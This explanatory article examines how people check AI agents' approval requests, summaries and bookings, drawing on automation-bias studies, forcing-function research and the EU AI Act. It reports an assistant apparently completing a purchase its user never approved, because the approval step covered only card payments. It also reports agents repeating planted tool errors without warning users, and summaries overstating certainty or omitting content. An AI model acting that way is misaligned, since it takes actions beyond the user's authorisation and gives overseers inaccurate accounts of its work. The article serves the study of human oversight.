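An approval request helps only if the agent waits for the answer. Benning uses Instinct, which NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) describes as an invite-only assistant that people text or call. According to Mint, Instinct sent her a link to approve buying a bikini. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase and could not cancel it. She says this happened because Instinct requires approval for credit card purchases, and this one used store credit. If she is right, the safeguard depended on the method of payment, when it should have depended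 on whether she was about to lose something she couldn't get back. A request should name the method of payment, including store credit, points and vouchers, because people can lose those too.

### A poor request and a good one

For the invented trip, a poor request might read as follows:

> I've found a great flight for your client meeting on Tuesday. It gets you there in plenty of time and fits your preferences. Shall I go ahead? **Approve / Cancel**

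It is polite and quick to read, but contains almost nothing the traveller can check. It has no price, date or flight time. "Fits your preferences" is the agent's opinion of its own work, and "your client meeting on Tuesday" states the error as if she already knew it to be true.

A better request for the same flight might contain these lines:

| Part of the request | What the traveller sees |
|---|---|
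| To be bought, copied from the airline's checkout page | One economy seat, **Tuesday 9 March**, departs 07:10, lands 08:25. $400 in total, from the credit card ending 4417 |
| Different from your instruction | You set a limit of $350. This fare is $50 higher |
| Assumed | The meeting is on Tuesday 9 March, from the client's message of 26 February. You need no checked bag |
| Not found | The address of the meeting, so the choice of airport is a guess |
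| Client's newest message, copied from your mailbox | 2 March: "Something has come up. Could we meet on **Wednesday** at the same time?" (open thread) |
| What you cannot undo | Free cancellation until 6 pm tomorrow. After that you lose the full fare |
| Your choices | Buy for $400 / Change something / Don't buy |

The software has put the days in bold without determining which is right. The agent's mistaken assumption that the meeting is on Tuesday is still in the request, under "Assumed". But the client's words, with a later date, are now a line or two away, so the traveller can find the error without already suspecting one.

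"Change something" matters because refusing the flight wouldn't tell the agent what was wrong, and the agent might offer her another one on Tuesday. Several participants in the first study wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting. Changing the request lets her correct the day once, before the agent uses it to look for another flight and write to the client.

This request takes perhaps 30 seconds to read, compared with five for the poor one. For a $400 ticket, the extra time costs about 21 cents. But someone who answers forty requests a day would spend almost 17 more minutes reading them, and she would soon start to skim. Small purchases need a shorter version, perhaps only the exact values and any difference from the instruction. If there are no differences, that line should still appear, with "none found" in it, because otherwise she can't tell whether the software compared the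 values. Similarly, two participants in the third study suspected that the overview had left something out when it showed few or no assumptions.

Nobody has tested this request. It combines the parts that participants said they used with remedies for the errors they missed, but the third study suggests that a clearer layout can make people more confident without making them more accurate. A developer could test the request by planting wrong days in a set of trips and counting how many of them people catch with each version. The test should also record how confident people are when they miss one, because a request that raises that confidence without changing d only makes a wrong flight easier to approve.

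## What gets people to check carefully

An approval request that puts the client's newest message next to the flight helps a traveller only if she reads both. The simplest way to get her to do that is to tell her to check. Researchers have tested that instruction, as well as training, second reviewers, accountability, practice with a faulty machine and screens that hold back the "approve" button.

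### Telling people to verify, and telling them why

Skitka's final report to NASA describes an experiment that tested several of these remedies together. The 144 students worked on a simulated flight, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge or a position on the map needed a response. Six times it failed to alert them when it should have, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. All the students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch every error.

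The students received one of three versions of the training. In the first, they were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and in the second, that they must. In the third, they were told that they must check, that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
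| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who heard an explanation of automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those who learned only that they could check. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but the training is worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes and prevents about a third of the errors.

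The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split when they published the study in 2000. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction on the screen gives people something to check, while a missing alert doesn't remind them of what they learned. If so, a traveller who knows about automation bias may look harder at a flight awaiting her approval, but she would be no more likely to notice that her agent never mentioned a change of date.

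In Skitka's study, ordering people to verify may have had no effect, or it may have helped as much as the explanation did. Skitka concluded that it had no effect, but each version of the training went to only about 32 pairs or individuals. With groups that small, telling people they "must" verify, rather than that they "can", could plausibly have led to anything from 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer.

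Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and this made no measurable difference either. The word appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't help participants tell which instructions to check. A line such as "AI can make mistakes, please review" above every approval request has the same weakness.

### A second reviewer

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. One student steered and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped to monitor the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Because the second student was also busy, the result may not apply to a reviewer with nothing else to do. It fits most offices, where the colleague who gives the second approval has other work.

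A companion study with 48 pilots at NASA Ames found that automation bias also persisted in professional crews. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the study could not show whether pairs did better than pilots flying alone.

Shared responsibility may explain why the second student did not help. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

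Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of an agent's errors. If a second reviewer is just as careful and works independently, the pair misses only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and catches 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 37%, the two together catch about 60%, the same as one careful reviewer, with twice as many people doing the checking.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers can miss different errors. If both check the Tuesday flight against the agent's summary, both will find that it matches, even if the summary has the wrong day. The traveller would do better to send her colleague the client's thread and ask "When is this meeting?" than to forward the booking and ask whether it looks fine.

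### Accountability

In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the task, so some may have been excusing mistakes they had already noticed. Still, the finding suggests people might check more if they knew they would have to answer for the result.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with pilots in the 1998 study that included the false engine-fire warning. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, in a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful people. Professional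 pilots may also take responsibility so seriously already that an experimenter's instructions add little.

A later experiment by the same research group, with 181 participants, had a clearer result. People who were accountable for their overall accuracy made fewer errors, while accountability for speed did not help. This suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for.

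Participants may instead have tried harder because they had a goal. Telling people that they will have to justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is what counts, and knowing this may be enough to make them check. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers some support for this explanation, because reward and feedback helped even though nobody had to justify an answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group the goal of being accurate and another the same goal plus an interview about their decisions.

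A manager can use the result without knowing which explanation is right. If she occasionally picks one of her assistant's approvals and asks which message he compared it with, she makes him accountable for checking, whereas asking every day how many requests he has cleared makes him accountable for speed. This takes her a few minutes. But if he has to explain the errors he approved and never the correct bookings he refused, he has a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which raises f.

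### Practice with a machine that fails

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed the work of 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could open the system's readings to check whether the aid was right.

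The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults.

| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
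| Students who missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Students who missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |

The groups were so small that 18% was two people, but the difference at the first fault is too large to dismiss. The warning alone evidently did little. By the second fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, presumably because the first fault had taught them what their training had left out.

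At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students in both groups accepted it. Experience with missed alarms had made students watch the system more closely while the aid was silent, but had not made them check what the aid told them. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, students who were given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

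When a machine fails at one function, people seem to lose trust in that function but keep trusting the others. This is sensible if the functions are independent, but in a language-model agent they often are not, because the same model reads the thread, chooses the flight and writes the email. A traveller whose agent once booked the wrong airport may check every airport afterwards but still accept its summaries without checking them.

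*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a follow-up study in which 88 engineering students used a similar simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine (20.4%) of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final error made no significant difference.

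Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only partly in the two hours before the experiment ended. People who use an agent for months, though, may well go back to checking less carefully.

The evidence for the effect of the early failure rests on 11 errors, made by 11 students. Five of these students had opened every reading they needed, but according to Reichenbach and colleagues, four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

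Someone with a new agent can get this kind of practice by asking it to summarise ten long threads she already knows well and to propose flights for trips she has already taken. If it makes a mistake, she learns what its mistakes look like before one costs her any money. She should test each function she intends to rely on, since she may learn nothing about its summaries from seeing it propose a bad flight. If the agent makes no mistakes in ten tries, she would learn more from a practice run in which the developer has planted a wrong day.

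### Forcing functions

Practice changes what a person expects of the agent. Another approach is to change the interface by adding a forcing function, a step that she cannot skip and that makes her think about the task before continuing. For example, a program might ask for her own answer before showing the machine's, or require her to give a reason for accepting a recommendation.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work on cognitive forcing functions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations of an AI system's advice, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating and cumbersome. If a company chooses the approval screen that users like most, those users may therefore catch fewer errors.

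Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions with a language model. Their 214 participants worked on writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The model produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft and decide whether to accept it. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group answered none.

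The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase the mental effort participants reported. Answering both sets of questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had tried both designs.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that designers should ask people to analyse the plan's argument instead of testing hypotheses about it. A simpler explanation may be that a question about assumptions directs the reader to a possible fault in the plan she is checking, while a "what if" question leads her to imagine a different plan. Imagining a different plan is more interesting, which could explain why people preferred the "what if" questions.

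The participants' habits of thought and their experience with generative AI affected how likely they were to change their minds about the model's work. But overreliance depended mainly on which questions they had to answer. This is encouraging, because a developer can change the questions more easily than they can change the users.

The experiment was about writing, and a reader can judge much of a draft by looking at it. The invented trip is harder to check because the plan contained no error. A question about the plan's assumptions would help only after the agent had decided that the meeting was on Tuesday. The agent could then ask the traveller where that day came from, and she would have to open the thread to answer.

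Forcing functions take time and can make people reject good work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk of relying too little on AI as a drawback, along with the extra mental burden. Suppose an agent gets 3% of its bookings wrong, and a question that takes the user 30 seconds, worth $0.25, raises d, the share of errors caught, from 0.6 to 0.7. The extra errors caught are worth 0.03 × 0.1 × L per booking, where L is the loss from missing a wrong booking, so the question pays for itself when L is more than about $83. If it also makes the user refuse another 5% of correct bookings, at $2 each, L has to be more than about $116. The question is therefore justified for a $400 flight but not for a $30 purchase.

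### Holding back the "approve" button

Some forcing functions are much simpler. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested warnings that direct people's attention to one important line before they can take a risk. These are some of their designs:

| Design | What the user had to do before continuing |
|---|---|
| Animated highlight | Wait two seconds while a yellow highlight moved from the button's text to the important line |
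| Gradual reveal | Wait four seconds while the important line appeared letter by letter |
| Swipe | Move the mouse across the line |
| Type | Retype the line, with pasting disabled |
| Extra pop-up | Click "OK" on a message asking her to look at the line |

The delay applied only to the risky button, and people could close the window or refuse at any time. An approval request could work the same way, letting the traveller click "Don't buy" immediately but "Buy" only after dealing with the important line.

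Bravo-Lillo and colleagues wanted to see how people behave when they think a risk is real, so they did not tell participants that they were studying security. In an earlier banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues, two-thirds of the people who played a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those who used their own passwords. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore paid people to review online games. One of the game websites appeared to require new software, and for some participants the installation window gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft".

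The researchers' preferred designs reduced the share of people who took the less safe option by up to half. A second experiment, in which a game requested access to all the computer's files, had effects of similar size, but it had fewer participants, so its results could more easily have been due to chance.

The third experiment tested whether the designs still worked once participants had become used to them. The highlighted line contained nothing useful many times, then changed to something they needed to know. Participants who saw the preferred designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change as those who saw an ordinary window. If about 14% notice with an ordinary window, as in the result that Vance and colleagues cite, then 28% to 42% would notice with the preferred designs, so most people would still miss the change the first time.

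Anyone who reads "Miicr0s0ft" closely can see that something is wrong with it, but "Tuesday 9 March" looks normal even when it is the wrong day for the flight. The traveller could retype the date correctly and still miss her meeting, because retyping proves only that she read it, not that she compared it with anything. To check the flight, she would have to type the day given in the client's newest message instead. Software could then compare her answer with the flight, so she would not need to notice the difference herself.

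Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to annoy people, and thought it might suit cases where a mistake would be particularly serious. Even a four-second wait adds up to almost three minutes a day for someone who answers forty requests. A bigger problem is that she may learn to look away during the wait.

### What careful users did

Researchers can also find out what works by watching people who catch errors. Liu and colleagues recorded the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people, mostly students, as they used a language model based on GPT-4 to rank items by their importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's answers and measured overreliance by the extent to which those errors appeared in people's final work.

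Participants with low overreliance read the task carefully before they started. They checked the model's answer, then worked more independently, and they often edited text after pasting it. Those with high overreliance tended to skip the task description, copy whole sections and return to the model's answer repeatedly. Some of them had doubts and asked the model follow-up questions, but still accepted the wrong answer.

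These are correlations. Reading the task first may help people catch errors, or it may just be something careful or knowledgeable people do. The conditions could also have exaggerated the copying. The researchers set a time limit so that participants would need the model's help, and participants knew they might be paid less if they did not take the experiment seriously. To test whether the habit itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read the task before seeing the model's answer.

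If the traveller asks her agent a follow-up question such as "Are you sure it's Tuesday?", the same model that misread the thread will answer, although asking can feel like a check. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which language models abandoned correct answers when people challenged them. The agent might therefore confirm a wrong day or withdraw a right one, so she would learn more from the client's message.

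### When a check becomes a recitation

Ghosh and colleagues trace forcing functions to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or take a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider a diagnosis. These routines make a check harder to forget, but people can complete them without checking anything.

Suppose a nurse has worked out a dose and asks a colleague to double-check it. If she says "Five millilitres, yes?", her colleague can agree without looking at the prescription. If she hands over the prescription and asks for the dose, her colleague has to work it out. The records would show both as a double-check, but only the second gives a real chance of catching an error. It also takes longer, which is why busy people tend to use the first.

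People stop checking carefully when they can give the expected answer without looking at the evidence, especially if the answer is nearly always the same. Someone who has answered "yes" to "Is the date correct?" for two hundred trips clicks "yes" before thinking about the date. Adding more questions makes this worse, because people spend less time on each one.

The traveller's checklist could ask "What day does the client's latest message give?" instead. The screen should hide the agent's answer until she has typed her own, or she will copy it. She may still answer from memory, so the question should include a link to the thread. At perhaps 20 seconds each time, this is too slow for every calendar entry but worth doing for a non-refundable flight.

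A completed checklist is weak evidence that anyone used it properly. A year of forms with every box ticked could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked. A better sign is that the people checking sometimes find a problem, as long as there are problems to find.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that companies use to select job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan, but would not normally include an agent that books flights. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

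These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Awareness of automation bias is not enough to make people check carefully, though it is reasonable to ask for. The students in Skitka's study knew about the bias, knew they had to verify every instruction and had accurate gauges in front of them, yet they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A company could help its overseers do better by letting them practise on cases the system gets wrong, and by asking for their own judgement before showing them the system's.

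For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This could catch many errors if both people compare the images themselves, but very few if the second person sees the first person's verdict before looking.

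## Checking a summary before relying on it

In the invented trip, the flight and the email were wrong because the summary was wrong. Comparing the summary's sentences with the client's thread catches some errors but not others, so how much of the thread someone has to read depends on the kind of error.

### Six ways a summary can mislead

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | In the thread | In the summary |
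|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The meeting starts at 10 | The meeting starts at 11 |
| Claim given to the wrong person | The client offers to pay for the hotel | You offered to pay for the hotel |
| Lost condition or negation | The client will sign if her lawyers approve | The client will sign |
| Overgeneral conclusion | One of the client's offices had a late delivery | The client's offices get late deliveries |
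| Outdated message treated as current | Tuesday in the first message, Wednesday in the last | The meeting is on Tuesday |
| Missing content | Visitors must show a passport at the door | Nothing about a passport |

A lost condition is easy to overlook because the sentence barely changes. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, a forecast that cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a statement that they "reached" it. A summary can also present somebody's claim as fact. If the client writes that she has reserved a room, a summary that says "a room is reserved" goes further than the evidence, since she may have forgotten to do it.

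A reader can find the first five kinds of error by checking each sentence of the summary against the thread. For the outdated message, she has to compare the sentence with the whole thread, because the client's first message does say Tuesday. She can't find missing content this way, because the summary has no sentence about the passport to check. For that, she has to read the thread and check whether the summary covers what each message says.

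Automated checks can have the same weakness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a language model that checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error, including swapped names, reversed negations and dropped qualifiers. The model looks for claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Leaving out a whole fact is not among the ten errors, so a summary that never mentioned the passport could pass.

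### How often summaries are wrong

The closest evidence on summaries of email threads comes from summaries of conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and a chatbot, each four to 20 turns long. About 30% of the summaries skipped at least one turn entirely, most often in the middle of the conversation. About 70% contained at least one of the errors researchers call hallucinations, such as a changed meaning, a wrong speaker or an invented detail.

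These figures probably overstate the risk to someone using a current agent. The summaries came from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, and the annotators also counted harmless additions, such as a guess at why somebody had asked a question. But the conversations had only two speakers, and a thread with five people gives a model more chances to attribute a promise to the wrong person.

Missing content seems to be more common than invented content. In an initial study of 80 summaries of software bug reports, *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found missing information in about 48% and fabricated content in about 12%. If all these faults mattered and no summary had both, someone who checked every sentence perfectly would still miss the omissions. She would find a fault in only about a fifth of the faulty summaries, so her d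 would be 0.2. In practice, much of what a summary leaves out doesn't matter, because summaries are meant to leave things out.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) also found more omissions than false statements in long answers about cancer research papers. GPT-5's answers had 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had 68, while neither model's answers contained anything false. But GPT-5's answers also included 62 points that the papers supported and the human experts had left out, and Gemini's included 51. Some of the omissions may therefore reflect different views of what was important.

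Newer models still make mistakes, though less often on some tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which repeats a 2024 test of agents on office work, found that the best models had stopped updating the wrong calendar event and almost never sent information to a wrong email address. They still sometimes misread data they had retrieved. When asked whether the number of engaged users had grown more than the average session length had, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth in users with the latest session length instead of its growth.

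*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with summaries written by people. On a five-point scale, readers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but rated those two models' summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The ratings don't show how many summaries contained an error, but they suggest that a summary's smoothness is a poor guide to its accuracy.

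Two widely quoted studies from 2025 tested models that companies have since replaced. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the EBU (2025) press release, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems of some kind, largely because of poor sourcing, which is different from getting the facts wrong. The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, according to the EBU and BBC report.

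Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts. The summaries came from ten models, among them DeepSeek, one of Meta's Llama models and several versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The paper reports that, in a direct comparison, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than summaries written by people to contain broad generalisations.

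That description is easy to misread because the figure behind it, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. If 10% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 35% of the models' summaries would, or three and a half times as many. If 40% of the human summaries did, about 76% of the models' would, or not quite twice as many. The difference is large in both cases. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, so it would be rash to assume the problem has gone away. The later test by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues included science articles but didn't measure overgeneralisation separately.

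None of these studies estimates e, the share of outputs with an error that matters, for summaries of a person's own email. They count errors by fixed definitions, but the traveller cares whether the summary would make her book the wrong flight.

### Errors that agents pass on

On long tasks, some agents also summarise their own earlier steps and continue from those summaries, which the user may never see. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) includes a case study of such summaries written by Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model. Two-thirds described uncertain matters as definite, and 47% left out approaches that had already failed.

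Other agents ask a second model, called a sub-agent, to read a document for them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (published September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested what happens when such a helper is wrong. They gave 14 models three tools and altered the tools' results. The last column covers only cases in which the model could give the right answer without the tool.

| Tool | What the researchers altered | Agent repeated the error | Repeated it despite knowing the answer |
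|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Replaced one main claim in a five-sentence summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | Changed every number by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models, for example, correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results. In a smaller test with 90 questions, four more powerful models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each repeated the planted error about half the time.

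The researchers planted the errors, so these percentages measure only what agents do once a tool has gone wrong. Repeating the sub-agent's claim was sometimes reasonable, since the agent had only the summary and no source text to compare it with. Agents repeated 24% of the false claims about well-known older papers and 55% of those about papers too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. A private email thread is more like the recent papers, because a model has no other knowledge of what the client wrote.

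The agents rarely warned the user, doing so in 4.2% of final answers that contained a planted error from a search or a calculation. Excluding Muse Glimmer, a Meta model that warned users in about half of its final answers that contained a planted search error, the figure was 1.5%.

Some agents gave the user a wrong number even though their reasoning showed signs of a problem. When two Qwen models repeated a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct number in 73% and 64%. These conflicts include complaints about rounding or formatting, so not all of them were real suspicions. Two smaller GPT-5.4 models mentioned conflicts in only 4% to 15% of cases, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning.

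If an agent gives no warning, that is weak evidence that its summary is right. Instructions to the agent helped a little in tests with six models. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the share of false sub-agent claims they repeated from 39.0% to 35.2%, and telling them to report conflicts reduced it to 38.0%.

### Who decides to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines when people check a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could also use a web search or any other source. Participants installed a browser extension that logged which pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to ask them afterwards whether they had checked.

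Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one web page other than an AI tool for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 were in between. But when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Judging by the logs, many people seem to check less selectively than they believe, although Yazan and colleagues think the two results agree. Part of the gap between the logs and people's descriptions may come from those who checked with another AI tool.

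People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, and people were more likely to open web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no measurable effect on whether they opened other sources.

An agent's enthusiasm is no extra reason to believe its summary. Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that included emojis and began with "Amazing question!". They didn't check any less than the others, but when the chatbot was wrong, their odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high. This estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from a slight increase to nearly four times the odds.

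Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate, but the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The traveller's question is different because the client's latest message settles which day is right. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but no individual did better on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual. The people who used more tools may have been better at searching, so the result is weak evidence for asking a second chatbot.

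Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. They also knew it was recording them, which probably made some check more than they would at home.

### A short procedure

If people can't feel which answers are wrong, they need a rule that doesn't depend on suspicion. The rule can depend on what they are about to do:

1. Mark the claims on which the next action depends. These are usually dates, names, amounts and promises, along with any "not", "if" or "unless".
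2. Open the source and find the passage behind each marked claim.
3. Read the latest message in full, even if the marked claims seem to be right.

Suppose the traveller's agent gives her this summary: "The client would like to meet on Tuesday 9 March at 10 am to discuss the contract. She has no objection to the price. A colleague will join by phone." The traveller is about to book a flight, so she needs the day, time and place of the meeting. She marks "Tuesday 9 March" and "10 am", and notices that the summary doesn't give an address. She can ignore the price for now, but she should check "no objection" before she sends the contract.

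If she starts from what the action requires, she can spot some of what the summary left out before she opens the thread. This works for things she knows she needs, such as an address, but she wouldn't have learned about a passport rule this way because she had no reason to expect one.

She should start with the newest message and work backwards, doing the second and third steps together. That way, she reads "Could we meet on Wednesday at the same time?" before the invitation for Tuesday.

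| What she does | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Marks the day and the time, and notices that the address is missing | 10 seconds |
| Opens the thread and reads the newest message | 20 seconds |
| Works backwards to find the time and look for an address | 40 seconds |

The check takes 70 seconds in total, which costs about $0.58 if her time is worth $0.50 a minute. If it catches nine out of ten wrong days and a wrong ticket costs $400, it pays for itself as long as the agent gets the day wrong more than about once in 600 trips.

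The procedure can still miss something in the middle of a thread, where Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries most often skipped a turn. If the newest message is only "Thanks!", the change of day may be two messages further up. Reading back to the last message she remembers reading herself is safer. This takes no extra time if only one message is new to her, but if she has never opened the thread, she has to read all of it. Someone who receives hundreds of summaries a week can only do this for a sample of them.

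### Whether citations help

A citation can make the second step faster. If clicking on "10 am" opens the message at the right sentence, the traveller might check the time in ten seconds instead of 30. However, the citations won't include any message the agent overlooked.

People also have to open the citation. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always provided links to its sources, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. There was a search button next to the chatbot, so people who wanted to check may have sensibly preferred to look for independent evidence. Still, participants hardly used the links for checking. The links may have reassured them anyway, as citations did in the study of shorter displays for agents. One participant gave the information behind the chatbot's answers as a reason for trusting it.

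Expert knowledge offers little protection against false citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts assessed a language model's answers to questions about research. They rarely noticed invented citation details, and then only by chance. One expert spotted an error because it was in their own name.

A citation mostly just reassures readers unless they open it and read around the quoted sentence. Email agents could make their citations more useful by adding the date of the cited message and the number of later messages. For example, "From the client's message of 26 February, one newer message" would give the traveller a reason to look further.

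### When to read the original instead

Checking a summary sometimes takes as long as reading the source. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute and needs 30 seconds to find the passage behind each marked claim. Checking four claims takes her two minutes, in which she could read 480 words, so she might as well read any source up to that length in full. If citations cut the search to ten seconds per claim, that limit falls to 160 words.

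If the traveller's thread has six messages of about 80 words, reading all of it takes two minutes, 50 seconds longer than the procedure. The extra time costs her about $0.42, but it lets her find anything the summary left out. If one thread in 50 has an omission that the procedure wouldn't reveal, and each one costs her $60 on average, reading everything avoids an average loss of $1.20 per thread. She would do better to skip the summary, which also takes time to read.

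A 12,000-word contract, by contrast, takes 50 minutes to read, while checking five marked claims takes two and a half, so the summary is worth having even if she checks it carefully. To reduce the risk of missing content, she can read in full the clauses where an omission would do the most harm, such as those on payment and cancellation. The contract's table of contents is a better guide to these clauses than the summary because it also lists the ones the agent left out.

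If one of the marked claims is wrong, she should trust the others less. The cause of the error, such as a badly scanned page or a confusion between two versions of the contract, has probably affected the agent's reading of other passages. The 50 minutes may then be worth spending, at least if she is about to sign.

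## Confirming a booking

The traveller knows from her client's latest message that the meeting is on Wednesday, but her agent can still get the booking wrong. Even after she has approved a sensible plan, it can choose the wrong airport or fare, or enter her name incorrectly.

### Approving a trip step by step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch such mistakes when they can step in. Each of the 248 participants used an agent for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, arranging a TV repair, setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time.

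About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, while the others had to accept it. About half of each set could step in while the agent worked, by approving an action, telling the agent what to change, or filling in the action themselves. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. The table shows how often tasks ended correctly in each group, for four of the tasks individually and for all six combined.

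| Task | No involvement | Approved steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a return flight (good plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a week in Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

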